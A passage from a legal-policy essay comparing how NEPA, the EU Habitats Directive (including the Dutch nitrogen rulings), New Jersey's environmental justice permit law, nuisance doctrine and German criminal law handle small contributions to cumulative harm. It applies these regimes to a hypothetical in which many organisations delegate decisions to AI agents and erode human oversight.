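Courts have also become more reluctant to stop a project over a flawed review. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, found that officials had not properly explained part of their approval of Willow, a large oil project in Alaska, but it left the approval in force while they corrected the mistake. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) describes another dispute, over whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires any NEPA review. Lawyers argued that case on 7 October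 2026.

MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026) reported that the House passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 249 to 176 on 1 December 2026. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to Geman's *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), the version before senators in early November, describes NEPA as a procedure for producing "an informational document" and adds that nothing in the statute "mandates a particular outcome", which puts the rule from *Methow Valley* into legislation.

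The more important change limits what a court can do about an inadequate review. Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the bill, explains that the court may only send the review back to the agency, and that the project keeps its approval in the meantime. The Senate's substitute kept this limit. Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a letter from law professors to the House, list the limit among the bill's twelve most harmful provisions. Bookbinder concedes that it changes less than one might think, because judges had already noticed that agencies usually reach the same decision after rewriting the study.

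The Act's effect on cumulative analysis is less clear. Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, writes that it requires agencies to leave out effects related to separate existing or future projects, which would largely end cumulative analysis in impact statements. But he may have confused it with the SPEED Act, a different bill that the House passed in December 2025. The wording he describes is very close to that bill's text as given in a U.S. House of Representatives committee report, under which agencies "may not consider" such effects. Much will also depend on the agencies' own procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) notes that the BAAJA, as introduced, gave agencies 180 days to revise these.

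Supporters of the cuts have a reasonable complaint about delay. A White House analysis that Waters cites put the average time to prepare an impact statement at about 4.2 years as of 2022, and the length of major statements at roughly 1,700 pages with appendices. Camacho and colleagues respond that earlier reforms were already working, since the median time had fallen to 2.2 years by 2024. Both figures can be right, because one is an average and the other is a median from a different year. Agencies can also speed up reviews without leaving out the effects of other people's projects.

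A law-following AI that drafts reviews for a federal agency would still have to draft them properly. A court can declare a review inadequate even if it cannot halt the project, so an AI that honestly predicts the court's judgment would recognise that an inadequate review breaks the law.

### The Habitats Directive

The Habitats Directive protects Natura 2000, a network of nature sites across the European Union. Under Article 6(3), a national authority first asks whether a project is likely to have a significant effect on a site, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". If it cannot rule out such an effect, it must assess how the project would affect the habitats and species the site exists to protect. It may approve the project only if it has ascertained that the project will not harm the site's integrity.

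The Court of Justice of the European Union read this strictly in its 2004 *Waddenzee* judgment, about mechanical cockle fishing in a Dutch coastal sea. It held that an authority may approve an activity only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains that it will be harmless. Under NEPA, an agency can report that a project's effects are unknown and still issue the permit.

As an exception, a government may approve a harmful project for "imperative reasons of overriding public interest", but only if it has no alternative and compensates for the damage, for example by creating habitat elsewhere. New Jersey has also adopted a duty to refuse, for certain permits in communities that already carry many environmental burdens.

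### Nitrogen in the Netherlands

Dutch farms keep many animals on little land, and their manure gives off ammonia. Cars, ships and factories add nitrogen oxides. Much of this nitrogen settles on heaths, bogs and dunes, where it feeds grasses and nettles that crowd out plants adapted to poor soil. Ecologists estimate a critical load for each habitat, above which nitrogen may damage it. For a living raised bog, this is about 500 mol (7 kilograms) of nitrogen per hectare per year. Many Dutch sites were already receiving far more than their critical loads.

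In 2015 the Dutch government introduced the Programma Aanpak Stikstof, a national nitrogen programme, to let building and farming continue. The government forecast that cleaner technology would reduce nitrogen deposits and that restoration work would strengthen the habitats, and it allotted part of the expected improvement to new projects in advance. A project that added no more than 0.05 mol of nitrogen per hectare per year, less than a gram, needed no permit. A project that added between 0.05 and 1 mol also needed no permit, though many businesses had to notify the authorities. A project that added more than 1 mol needed a permit, which used up part of the allotment. If the allotment for a site had nearly run out, the permit threshold there fell from 1 mol to 0.05.

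The programme was a serious attempt to manage total nitrogen deposits. Officials modelled deposits across the country and reserved room for the small contributions they exempted. But two environmental groups challenged permits that relied on the programme, and in 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

In November 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that a country may assess many projects together in advance, and may exempt those below a threshold, but only if the assessment leaves no reasonable scientific doubt that each site will be safe. An authority may not count the benefits of future measures if those benefits are uncertain when it makes the assessment. The Court added that where a habitat is already in poor condition, the scope for authorising further activities that could harm it "seems necessarily limited".

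On 29 May 2019 the Council of State held that the Dutch programme failed this test. Authorities could no longer use it to grant permits, and small deposits were no longer exempt. By a widely repeated estimate, about 18,000 building and infrastructure projects stalled. Thousands of businesses, many of them livestock farms, had notified the authorities as the rules required and now needed permits they did not have. In March 2020 the government lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour, partly to cut nitrogen emissions so that new housing could be approved.

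### Why exempting small deposits failed

A threshold for one project is safe only if all the projects below it are safe together. Let *K* be the critical load, *D* the nitrogen already arriving, *t* the threshold and *n* the number of projects that use the exemption. In the worst case they add *nt* in total, so the exemption is safe if

*nt* ≤ *K* − *D*.

If a site has a critical load of 500 mol and existing deposits of 400 mol, it has room for 100 projects of 1 mol each, or 2,000 projects of 0.05 mol. If existing deposits are 1,500 mol, it has no room, and no threshold above zero is acceptable. This example simplifies the law, which protects a site's actual condition rather than a number, but it shows why the size of one deposit could not determine whether that deposit was permissible.

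Dutch officials understood this arithmetic. They relied on an expected fall in deposits, and on restoration work intended to protect the habitats until that happened. The exemption failed because the projects were certain to add nitrogen, while the improvements meant to offset it were partly a forecast. The government would have had a much stronger case if it had secured the reductions before exempting small deposits.

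A second exemption failed for a similar reason. In 2021 the government exempted the nitrogen emissions of construction work because they are small and temporary. The Council of State rejected the exemption in November 2022, in a case about Porthos, a project to store carbon dioxide from Rotterdam's port under the North Sea. In August 2023 it let Porthos go ahead because a study of the project's own deposits at the affected sites had ruled out significant harm. The directive therefore allows a small contribution to a damaged site if someone shows that this particular contribution will do no significant harm.

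The Council of State tightened the rules further in December 2024. Until then, a farmer who replaced an old barn with a new one could avoid a permit by showing that total emissions would not rise. The court ruled that authorities may no longer subtract old emissions from new ones when deciding whether a project needs a permit. They can consider the saving later, in the full assessment, but only if the reduction is not needed to protect nature. The ruling also applied to changes that businesses had made since 2020, although it gave them until 2030 to obtain permits.

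In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, the district court in The Hague ruled on total nitrogen deposition rather than on a single project. It ordered the state to bring half of the nitrogen-sensitive area in protected sites below its critical load by the end of 2030 or pay a €10 million penalty. The state appealed. That year ministers also proposed to disregard calculated deposits below 1 mol, arguing that the model cannot reliably trace smaller amounts to a single source. That may be true, but a thousand sources that are each too small to trace still add nitrogen to protected sites.

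### The 701st request under both models

NEPA does not cover the 701st request. A private lender takes no federal action when it hands its decisions to an agent, and a local benefits office usually does not either. Federal funding for the agents might change that, but NEPA would still not cover the loss of staff who can overrule an agent, because that harm is social. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, so residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could not use it to require a study of their fear of another accident.

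A legislature could write a similar statute for delegation. A public agency would then have to count the 700 earlier hand-overs and those it expects, and estimate how many people in the region could still examine an agent's decision. It would also compare alternatives, such as requiring each organisation to keep two trained reviewers. An AI agent would have to wait until the agency finished the study. The agency could then approve the hand-over however bad the findings were, and the AI agent would have no legal reason to refuse it.

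Under a statute modelled on the Habitats Directive, the authority would probably have to refuse the 701st organisation's request, and a law-following AI would then have to decline the work. Nobody knows at what point a region loses the ability to correct bad decisions, and with few capable staff left, the authority could hardly rule out harm from one more delegation. Under a statute that required only a study, this uncertainty would be recorded but would not by itself stop the request.

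The Dutch experience also shows a problem with this model. Long-established farms with valid permits kept emitting while builders who would have added very little had to wait. In the hypothetical region, the first 700 organisations would keep their agents, and the restriction would fall on the 701st even though the others had mostly caused the problem. Cutting the total would require a duty on the earlier contributors or, as in the Greenpeace case, on the state.

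The nitrogen dispute shows that a law-following AI could sometimes refuse a small contribution because of the total, even when a national rule appears to exempt it. Suppose an agent managed a Dutch dairy farm in December 2018, and the farmer asked it to add cows whose emissions would deposit half a mol of nitrogen per hectare on a nearby bog. Dutch rules required only a notification. But EU law overrides conflicting national rules, and the Court of Justice had just explained how certain the science had to be. An agent that honestly predicted the Council of State's next ruling would have had good grounds to advise against the expansion, or to decline to arrange it without a proper assessment.

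That agent could have pointed to a bog that the government had designated for protection, a directive that forbade harming it, and an authority that could grant or refuse a permit. The 701st organisation signs a contract with a software supplier, which no public body has to approve, so there is no decision that a duty to study or a duty to refuse could apply to.

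## New Jersey's permit denials in communities that already carry many burdens

New Jersey requires its environment department to deny permits to some new plants partly because of pollution that other people caused. A scrapyard that would get its permits in a quiet suburb can be denied them a few miles away, in a neighbourhood that already has heavy traffic, contaminated land and other scrapyards. New Jersey's officials count a neighbourhood's burdens and compare the total with that of less burdened places. This is easier than the task of Dutch authorities, who have to rule out reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a bog.

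New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law, formally *An Act concerning the disproportionate environmental and public health impacts of pollution*, dates from 18 September 2020. Its permit requirements did not apply until the Department of Environmental Protection's detailed rules took effect on 17 April 2023. *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* (Antzoulis, 2026) describes it as the first state statute to set up a formal environmental justice programme. The legislature wanted to correct what it found to be a long history of low-income communities and communities of colour hosting a disproportionate number of polluting facilities.

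### Which places and which plants

The law protects "overburdened communities" and identifies them by who lives there. It looks at census block groups, the small areas that the US Census Bureau uses for local statistics. A block group qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- At least 35 per cent of households have low incomes, meaning no more than twice the federal poverty threshold.
- At least 40 per cent of residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribal community.
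- At least 40 per cent of households have limited English, meaning that no adult in the home speaks it "very well".

These tests do not measure pollution, so a block group with clean air and plenty of trees can be an overburdened community. Its actual burdens matter only at a later stage.

The law covers eight types of facility: major sources of air pollution such as power stations, waste incinerators, sludge plants, very large sewage works, waste transfer stations and large recycling plants, scrapyards, landfills, and most medical waste incinerators. The owner must go through the process when it applies for a state environmental permit to build or expand one of these or to renew a major air pollution permit. Warehouses are not on the list, even if they bring hundreds of trucks a day. But those trucks add to the neighbourhood's burdens, which may count against a company that later applies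 to open a listed facility there, such as a scrapyard.

### Counting the burdens

NJDEP's presentation *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025) lists 26 "stressors". Many involve pollution, such as ozone, fine particles, heavy truck traffic and contaminated sites. Others are living conditions, including flooding, possible lead exposure, a lack of trees and unemployment.

The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Definitions* set out two comparisons for the department to make. For each stressor, the department finds the median among block groups in the state and the median among those in the county, leaving out other overburdened communities. If the community's figure is higher than the lower of these two medians, the stressor is "adverse". The department then counts the community's adverse stressors and compares the count with the typical count elsewhere, again using the lower of the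 state and county medians. A community with a higher count has "adverse cumulative stressors".

Let *S* be the number of adverse stressors in the community and *M* the median number it is compared with. The facility has a "disproportionate impact" in either of two situations:

1. *S* is no higher than *M* now, but the facility would push it above *M*.
2. *S* is already higher than *M*, and the facility would add to at least one adverse stressor.

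A hypothetical company wants to open a scrapyard in a half-square-mile block group that already has one. The community has 18 adverse stressors. The median count is 13 for the state and 11 for the county, so *M* is 11 and the community is well above it. The New Jersey Administrative Code measures scrapyards by sites per square mile, and the new yard would raise that figure from two to four. If most of the comparison areas have no scrapyard, their median is zero and this stressor is already adverse. The new yard would add to the stressor however cleanly it operated, so the department would have to refuse the permit unless an exception applied.

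Different facts would change the result, as these invented examples show. *M* is 11 in each.

| Proposal | Adverse stressors before | Adverse stressors after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scrapyard described above | 18 | 18 | Refusal |
| New recycling plant that adds only to stressors that stay below their medians | 18 | 18 | Approval with conditions |
| New transfer station whose trucks push traffic above the median | 11 | 12 | Refusal |
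| The same transfer station in a less burdened community | 8 | 9 | Approval with conditions |
| Expansion of the existing scrapyard | 18 | 18 | Approval with conditions |

The count is a crude measure because traffic counts as one adverse stressor whether it is just above the median or ten times the median. Trucks can also affect several stressors at once, because the list includes traffic, fine particles and the cancer risk from diesel fumes. But the method uses public data, and a company can check most of the result before it buys land.

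### The impact statement and the hearing

An applicant must write an environmental justice impact statement before the department will consider its application complete. The statement describes the community's existing stressors, what the facility would add, and which of those additions the applicant cannot avoid. The applicant sends it to the department and the municipality at least 60 days before a public hearing in the community. The applicant must also advertise the hearing in at least two newspapers, including a local non-English one where relevant. The department decides no sooner than 45 days after the hearing.

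According to NJDEP, the rules also require the applicant to answer every public comment in writing. Until the decision, the process resembles a federal environmental review, which informs officials but leaves them free to approve the project.

### "Cause or contribute to"

The department must deny a permit for a new facility if it would, "together with other environmental or public health stressors", "cause or contribute to" a cumulative burden higher than other communities bear. A facility would "cause" such a burden if it raised the community's burden above that level, and "contribute to" one if it added to a burden already above it. The department does not have to show that the facility alone would make anybody ill, or that the burden would disappear without the facility.

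Under this wording, the existing burden is the reason for refusing the permit in the scrapyard example, so the scrapyard cannot use the small contributor's usual excuse that the harm would be there anyway. Nor can it avoid refusal by running more cleanly, because its mere presence adds to an adverse stressor. But a facility that would add to adverse stressors only through its trucks could avoid refusal by switching to electric ones or routing them away from homes, if those changes removed its contribution.

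A new facility that cannot do this must serve a "compelling public interest" in the community. The rules define this as an essential environmental, health or safety need of the residents that no other reasonably available means could meet. Jobs and tax revenue do not count. Even then, the department may approve the facility only with conditions to protect public health.

The law allows the department to impose conditions on expansions and on renewals of major air permits, but not to refuse them. Older plants therefore keep running, as the long-established farms did in the Netherlands, though officials can use the conditions to demand improvements.

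### The backup power plant in Newark

New Jersey's best-known decision about a burdened community was to approve a gas-fired power station for a huge sewage treatment plant in Newark. The Passaic Valley Sewerage Commission runs the plant, which is next to the Ironbound, an industrial neighbourhood with a heavy pollution burden. When Superstorm Sandy cut the plant's power in 2012, 840 million gallons of raw sewage flowed into nearby waterways, according to NBC New York. The commission proposed the $180 million power station to keep the plant running in another emergency. Many residents hoped the new law would stop it.

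ROI-NJ's *DEP gives 'limited' approval to creation of backup power plant* (2024) describes the department's July 2024 decision on the Newark plant as a very limited approval, for emergency use only. ABC News' *New Jersey to allow power plant hotly fought by Newark residents* reported that the state's environmental commissioner, Shawn LaTourette, defended the decision by pointing out that people do not stop flushing their toilets in a power cut. The department attached 11 special conditions, including a compliance report every six months.

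The department did not make this decision under the 2023 rules, so the decision does not show that mandatory refusal failed. Officials used an earlier administrative order that let them add conditions to permits, according to *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey*, a note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The note also describes the application as a request to modify a permit. Under the 2023 rules, the department might well have treated the power station as an expansion of the sewage plant, which it could not have refused either. If the station had counted as a new facility, the argument would have been about whether preventing sewage spills met an essential local need and whether batteries or solar power could have met it.

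The sewerage commission approved the project by six votes to two after a five-hour hearing, according to EHN's *New gas plant approved in Newark despite community objections*. The commission added pollution monitors but rejected full reliance on batteries or solar power. The Ironbound Community Corporation, a local non-profit, had already appealed the state permit, as e-mc2.gr's *Fourth Power Plant Approved in Newark Despite Tearful Protests From Ironbound Residents* reported.

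### Industry's objections

A chapter of the Institute of Scrap Recycling Industries, which represents more than fifty recycling businesses in the state, challenged the rules in court. So did a labour-management group linked to a construction workers' union. The New Jersey Appellate Division rejected all their arguments on 5 January 2026 in *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (2026).

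One of their complaints was that the rules are too vague, because they do not specify which pollution controls will satisfy the department, so a company cannot be sure what it will have to build. The judges replied that applicants propose the controls, in an order set by the rules, and can ask the department for the community's stressor figures beforehand. This reasonably answers the concern that a company cannot tell what the rules require, but it is less help to a company trying to estimate a project's cost years in advance.

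The challengers also argued that the rules count problems unrelated to a facility's pollution, such as unemployment or a lack of trees. The department replied that it uses these stressors to describe the community's existing conditions, not to assign blame for them. The judges agreed, relying on the statute's broad definition of stressors, which includes "conditions that may cause potential public health impacts". They also rejected the complaint that the rules count scrapyards twice, once as regulated facilities and once as stressors, because the legislature had put scrapyards on both lists.

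Under this reasoning, a new applicant is not blamed for its neighbours' pollution, but its permit still depends on what earlier companies did, and most of those companies still operate. An applicant for a small, clean plant can reasonably find that unfair. The department's best reply is that otherwise residents would bear the harm, since each plant in turn could point to the pollution from all the others.

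The objection about jobs is stronger. Unemployment counts as a stressor, yet a company cannot use the jobs it would bring to show a compelling public interest. The judges accepted the department's explanation that promises of local hiring are hard to measure and enforce, and that a plant might not employ its neighbours at all. That explanation is a better reason to demand good evidence of local jobs than to ignore them altogether.

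The last dispute concerns the word "new". The rules count an existing facility as new if it changes its use in a way that adds to a stressor, or if it operated before April 2023 without a required permit. A scrapyard that has run the same way for decades could therefore face refusal because it lacked a required permit. The judges held that "new" can mean changed from a former state, and that a company should not benefit from having avoided oversight. The second reason is much more convincing, because a scrapyard that merely lacked a permit has not changed.

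### Review by the state Supreme Court

The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July 2026 to hear the case. Antzoulis lists the disputed parts of the rules:

- They apply to facilities in block groups where nobody lives, if an overburdened community lies immediately next door.
- They treat existing facilities without the required approvals as new.
- They require some large air polluters to use the most effective workable pollution controls, without regard to cost.
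- The department issued its online map of stressors without the formal procedure for making rules.

The union group points out that in March 2026 the department told applicants to use its newly updated data, which seems inconsistent with calling the map optional guidance. The group also wants the court to reconsider how far judges should defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The Appellate Division had relied heavily on such deference.

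The parties' briefs were due by the end of September 2026, and outside groups had until 5 October to submit theirs. The rules remain in force during the appeal. The court is not reviewing the list of stressors, the use of medians or the duty to refuse, so the central design will survive even if the challengers win on every issue.

### The 701st request under New Jersey's design

The law does not apply to a lender or benefits office that hands its decisions to an AI agent, since neither is a listed facility or needs an environmental permit to delegate them. A legislature could copy the law's design fairly closely, but it would need to require a permit for such delegations, measure how much human control each region still has, and list the conditions that weaken that control.

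The list might include a shortage of trained reviewers, long waits to reach a person who can change a decision, and heavy reliance on a single supplier's agents. Suppose the region is worse than the median on seven of ten measures, while a typical region is worse on four. The 701st organisation plans to dismiss its last two reviewers. This would worsen a shortage that is already adverse, so the authority would have to refuse.

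The organisation could still get its permit by keeping enough practised reviewers to avoid adding to the shortage. Lower costs would not justify an exception, but a benefits office might qualify if it had no other way to pay disabled claimants on time. The authority could require the first 700 organisations to retrain staff when their permits came up for renewal, provided the statute made those permits expire.

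A law-following AI would only need to check whether its principal had a permit, and decline to take over the decisions if the principal had none. The authority would track the regional total and decide how much delegation was too much.

New Jersey's use of medians would be a serious weakness here. Medians work for pollution because some neighbourhoods have much more of it than others, and the department expects the general standard to improve over time. Gradual disempowerment could affect every region at about the same speed. The median would then decline too, and the authority might never find a region that was unusually short of human control. A legislature could avoid this by comparing each region with a fixed level, such as the median in the year the law passed.

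## Pollution by many hands: nuisance law when no single polluter does the damage

New Jersey's department can refuse a scrapyard only because a statute requires it to. Nuisance law comes mostly from judges, who have used it since the nineteenth century to stop small contributions to a shared harm without waiting for a legislature to set a limit or divide it among polluters. A miller whose stream stank could ask a court to stop one butcher upstream, even if the butcher's share of the pollution was tiny and many others would keep polluting.

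### Private and public nuisance

A private nuisance, such as smoke, noise or a smell, interferes with someone's use and enjoyment of land without physically trespassing on it. Open Casebook's *Nuisance*, a chapter for law students, follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts in defining a public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public holds in common, such as the right to use a highway. The Restatement is a summary of American case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it. A stench can be both kinds of nuisance if it spoils one owner's land and sickens the whole neighbourhood.

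"Unreasonable" describes the interference more than the defendant's conduct, so a carefully run factory can still be a nuisance. In private nuisance cases, courts following the Restatement mainly weigh the gravity of the harm against the usefulness of the activity. In public nuisance cases, a court may consider whether the activity significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience, and whether the defendant knows that it has a lasting effect. Neighbours must put up with some noise and cooking smells because they also produce them.

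Open Casebook observes that a judge who weighs interests in this way resembles a regulator but does not answer to voters. Unlike a regulator, the judge adds up the polluters' contributions only when somebody sues.

### Wheelbarrows, fairground organs and blood

The English case *Thorpe v. Brumfitt* (1873) was a dispute about a blocked passage to an inn's yard. LawTeacher's *Thorpe v Brumfitt (1873)* (2018) explains that several people's carts blocked the passage, and the defendants argued that the court could not hold any one of them responsible for the whole obstruction. Lord Justice James replied that one wheelbarrow left on a path may inconvenience nobody, but a hundred may block it, and none of the hundred owners can defend himself by saying that his own did no damage.

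In *Lambton v. Mellish* (1894), a neighbour sued two rival refreshment contractors whose merry-go-round organs played for much of the day beside an English common. One contractor argued that two lawful noises cannot add up to an unlawful one. Mr Justice Chitty rejected this, holding that each man had to answer for his own share in the noise because he could hear the other's organ and knew he was adding to it.

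In *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881), the Supreme Court of Maryland went further, because there were many polluters and the defendant's share was very small. William Woodyear owned a flour mill in Baltimore. About a mile upstream, Henry Schaefer ran a slaughterhouse that, by his account, released no more than 15 buckets of blood a week, which nobody could detect a hundred yards away. But other slaughterhouses, breweries and soap factories used the same streams as sewers. The stench at the mill made workers ill and sometimes forced them to stop work.

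The judges ordered an injunction even though they accepted that Schaefer's contribution might be "slight and scarcely appreciable", and that stopping it would leave Woodyear almost as badly off. They compared the blood to poison in a cup, where one drop may be harmless but fifty drops from fifty people may kill. The order covered all blood and offal from Schaefer's premises and did not allow him to discharge even a fair share. Under Feinberg's solution for car exhaust, by contrast, a contributor does wrong only by exceeding a share that an authority has already set.

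In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), 26 mill owners had each put a nominal amount of waste into one creek. A New York court allowed a landowner downstream to sue them together for an injunction. Otherwise, the landowner might have had to bring 26 lawsuits, each against an owner whose waste alone did little harm.

*Woodyear* also shows that starting early does not protect a contributor. The stream had caused no serious trouble until about eight years before the case. The Maryland judges recognised that the harm might appear only after the number of contributors had grown, and they did not blame Woodyear for waiting. They added that long practice gives nobody a right to continue a public nuisance. A nuisance injunction can reach the oldest slaughterhouse on the stream as easily as the newest, whereas old Dutch farms and New Jersey plants kept their permission while newcomers faced refusal.

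### Causation when nobody's share is decisive

In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Under that test, everyone who pollutes a stream can escape liability. Suppose 20 butchers each release 15 buckets of blood a week into a stream, 300 in total, and anything above 200 a week makes the water foul. One butcher's 15 buckets would do no damage alone. If any one butcher stopped, the other 19 would still release 285, and the stream would still be foul.

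More generally, let each of *n* contributors add an amount *q* of pollution to a stream that becomes foul when the total exceeds *T*. No single contribution is enough to cause the harm if *q* ≤ *T*, and none is necessary for it if (*n* − 1)*q* > *T*. When both conditions hold, every contributor can truthfully say that the stream would have been foul without its contribution.

Nineteenth-century judges refused to accept other people's pollution as a defence. In *Crossley v. Lightowler* (1867), the owners of an English dye works argued that the river was already dirty when their waste reached it. The Lord Chancellor replied that accepting this argument would in effect make their pollution lawful, so they could continue even after the manufacturer downstream had stopped everybody else. In *Blair v. Deakin* (1887), Mr Justice Kay imagined factories laughing at a victim who could not sue any of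 them because none did enough damage alone. He thought such a law would be most unjust.

These cases were mainly about injunctions. Damages are harder to award because a court must decide how much of the loss each contributor should pay. The Supreme Court of Iowa (1904) held that someone who acts separately, especially without knowing what the others are doing, is liable only for the direct results of their own acts. A small polluter might therefore owe very little in damages and still have to stop polluting.

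### What the contributor knows

Section 840E of the Restatement states the main rule from the river cases, that a defendant can be liable for its own contribution to a nuisance even when others also contribute. The comments to the section add that an act that would be reasonable alone can be unreasonable if the contributor knows what the others are doing.

Knowledge matters because whether an act is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Emptying a bucket of blood into a clean, fast river may be reasonable, but someone who does it knowing that 19 neighbours do the same is choosing to add to a foul stream. Knowledge also partly answers the complaint that the law holds people responsible for a coincidence. The two organ owners had not agreed to make a noise together, but each could hear the combined noise and chose to keep playing.

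It can also affect whether the law treats the harm as intentional. Under a jury instruction published by the Wisconsin State Law Library, a defendant causes a nuisance intentionally if it knows that its conduct is causing one or is substantially certain to cause one. The defendant need not mean any harm and may even have a laudable purpose.

Courts do not always consider separately what a defendant knew. The Maryland judges never discussed what Schaefer knew, but he could hardly have claimed ignorance, because he listed the other businesses fouling the stream in his own defence. When a plaintiff seeks an injunction, the defendant learns of the combined pollution from the lawsuit, so ignorance is a weaker excuse for continuing to pollute than for having polluted before.

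### Greenhouse gases

Climate change is the hardest test of this doctrine, because almost everyone contributes and most contributors are outside any one court's jurisdiction. In 2019 Mike Smith, a Māori elder, sued seven New Zealand companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, a steelmaker and a coal miner. He claimed that climate change was damaging coastal land in which he had an interest, and asked the court to order the companies to reach net zero emissions by 2050. By his account they were responsible for about a third of the country's reported emissions. The companies put their share of the world total at no more than 0.2 per cent. Smith did not dispute that they had complied with every environmental regulation.

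New Zealand's Court of Appeal dismissed the claim before trial. It reasoned that the old nuisance cases involved a limited number of known contributors, all of them in court, and that stopping these seven companies would not stop the harm. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Michael John Smith v Fonterra Co-operative Group Limited* (2024). It pointed to *Woodyear* and similar cases, in which courts had restrained one polluter even though many others were not in court. It allowed the claim to go to trial, but did not decide that the companies were liable or that the old cases necessarily extend to greenhouse gases.

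The judges did settle one point of law, that conduct can be a public nuisance in New Zealand even if it is not otherwise unlawful. Complying with regulations therefore does not by itself defeat a claim. The test is whether the conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with public rights.

The judges also indicated that the doctrine has a lower limit. People who drive, cook and heat their homes jointly contribute to climate change, but the judges thought these ordinary activities would plainly not meet the test. They treated household emissions as part of the give and take of living in society. This limit is sensible, since without it anyone could sue anyone else over everyday emissions. But it is hard to reconcile with *Woodyear*, where the Maryland court made no such allowance for a slaughterhouse and found a barely detectable contribution enough for an injunction.

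New Zealand's Parliament ended Smith's case before it reached trial. The New Zealand Government's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* proposed that nobody should be liable in tort for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions. The bill named Smith's case and applied to claims already in progress. CNA's *New Zealand blocks lawsuits against firms over climate harm* (2026) reported that it passed by 67 votes to 53 on 18 August. It received royal assent on 23 August, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (Tort Liability) Amendment Bill* (2026), and became law the next day. Bookman's *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (2026) calls it the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively.

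The New Zealand National Party's *Government clarifies climate change tort law* (2026) reports the justice minister's argument that the lawsuit risked creating a regime that contradicted the one Parliament had already enacted, and that it was creating uncertainty for businesses. The first reason has some force, because New Zealand already has national emissions budgets and a trading scheme, and a judge's timetable for individual companies could conflict with them. But it does not explain why Parliament had to stop a case in progress rather than wait to see whether the trial judge ordered anything incompatible. Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change related tort* notes that criminal liability and judicial review remain available, and that Smith has begun a separate challenge to the government's decision to introduce the law.

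Meanwhile, a German court had considered an even more distant connection between emitter and victim. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, feared that a swollen glacial lake would flood his house. He sued RWE, a German energy company, under a property rule that resembles private nuisance. He alleged that RWE had caused 0.47 per cent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, a figure later revised to 0.38 per cent. He asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of flood protection, initially about €17,000.

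The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the judges considered the risk to the house too low. An expert had put the chance of a flood reaching it within 30 years at about 1 per cent. But the judges also reasoned that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its share of distant harm, even though countless others also emit. Because Lliuya lost on the facts, other German courts need not follow that reasoning. His claim avoided one of Smith's difficulties, since he sought a fraction of a cost from RWE and no judge had to set the company's future emissions.

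In the United States, the main dispute is over which law applies. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act displaced federal common-law nuisance claims against power companies for their carbon dioxide emissions. Plaintiffs have since relied on state law. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy, and the companies asked the Supreme Court to block the case (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*, 2026). The Trump administration also urged the justices to end it (Thakore and Kim, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026).

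The Court heard argument on 5 October 2026. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, considered the outcome open. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, reports that the ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed. These claims also accuse the companies of misleading the public about climate change. A victory for Boulder might therefore offer little guidance on a company that added to the total without deceiving anybody.

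### The cumulative offence

German criminal law can punish small contributions to pollution without proof that the total has done damage. Under section 324 of the German Criminal Code, anyone who pollutes a body of water or otherwise worsens its quality without authorisation faces up to five years in prison. In 1986 the criminal-law scholar Lothar Kuhlen used this provision to explain what he called a cumulative offence. One small discharge may not endanger a river, but the law can still punish it if many such discharges would do serious harm and many people could realistically be expected to make them without a ban.

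A prosecutor therefore only has to prove that the defendant made the water worse without permission, not that fish died or who the other polluters were. German lawyers generally do not count wholly trivial changes. A cumulative offence allows the state to act before the total becomes harmful, whereas in *Woodyear* the stream already stank when the court intervened.

Critics object that this punishes people for what others do. German criminal law requires personal guilt, yet the gravity of a discharge that is harmless on its own seems to come entirely from discharges that other people have made or might make. Defenders reply that the polluter takes advantage of everyone else's restraint. Similarly, one tax evader does not bankrupt the state, but few people think that makes evasion innocent. This reply justifies having an offence better than it justifies a heavy sentence, because a person who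 makes one small discharge has broken a fair rule but has not caused the damage that many discharges cause together.

Kuhlen's idea explains why a legislature might ban a small act, but it does not let courts create such bans. Germany's constitution forbids punishing someone for an act that no statute made criminal at the time, and no German statute makes it a crime to make one more lawful delegation to an AI agent.

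### No public right to a human decision

Nuisance law fits the structure of the 701st request more closely than any other part of the common law. The organisation could not defend itself by pointing to the other 700, or by showing that the region would have lost its capable staff anyway. In New Zealand, at least, it could not rely solely on delegation being lawful. Its share of the delegations would be 1 in 701, or about 0.14 per cent, not far below the combined share of world emissions that the seven companies in *Smith* acknowledged. A court would still have to decide whether that share was substantial or trivial, like the emissions from a household cooker.

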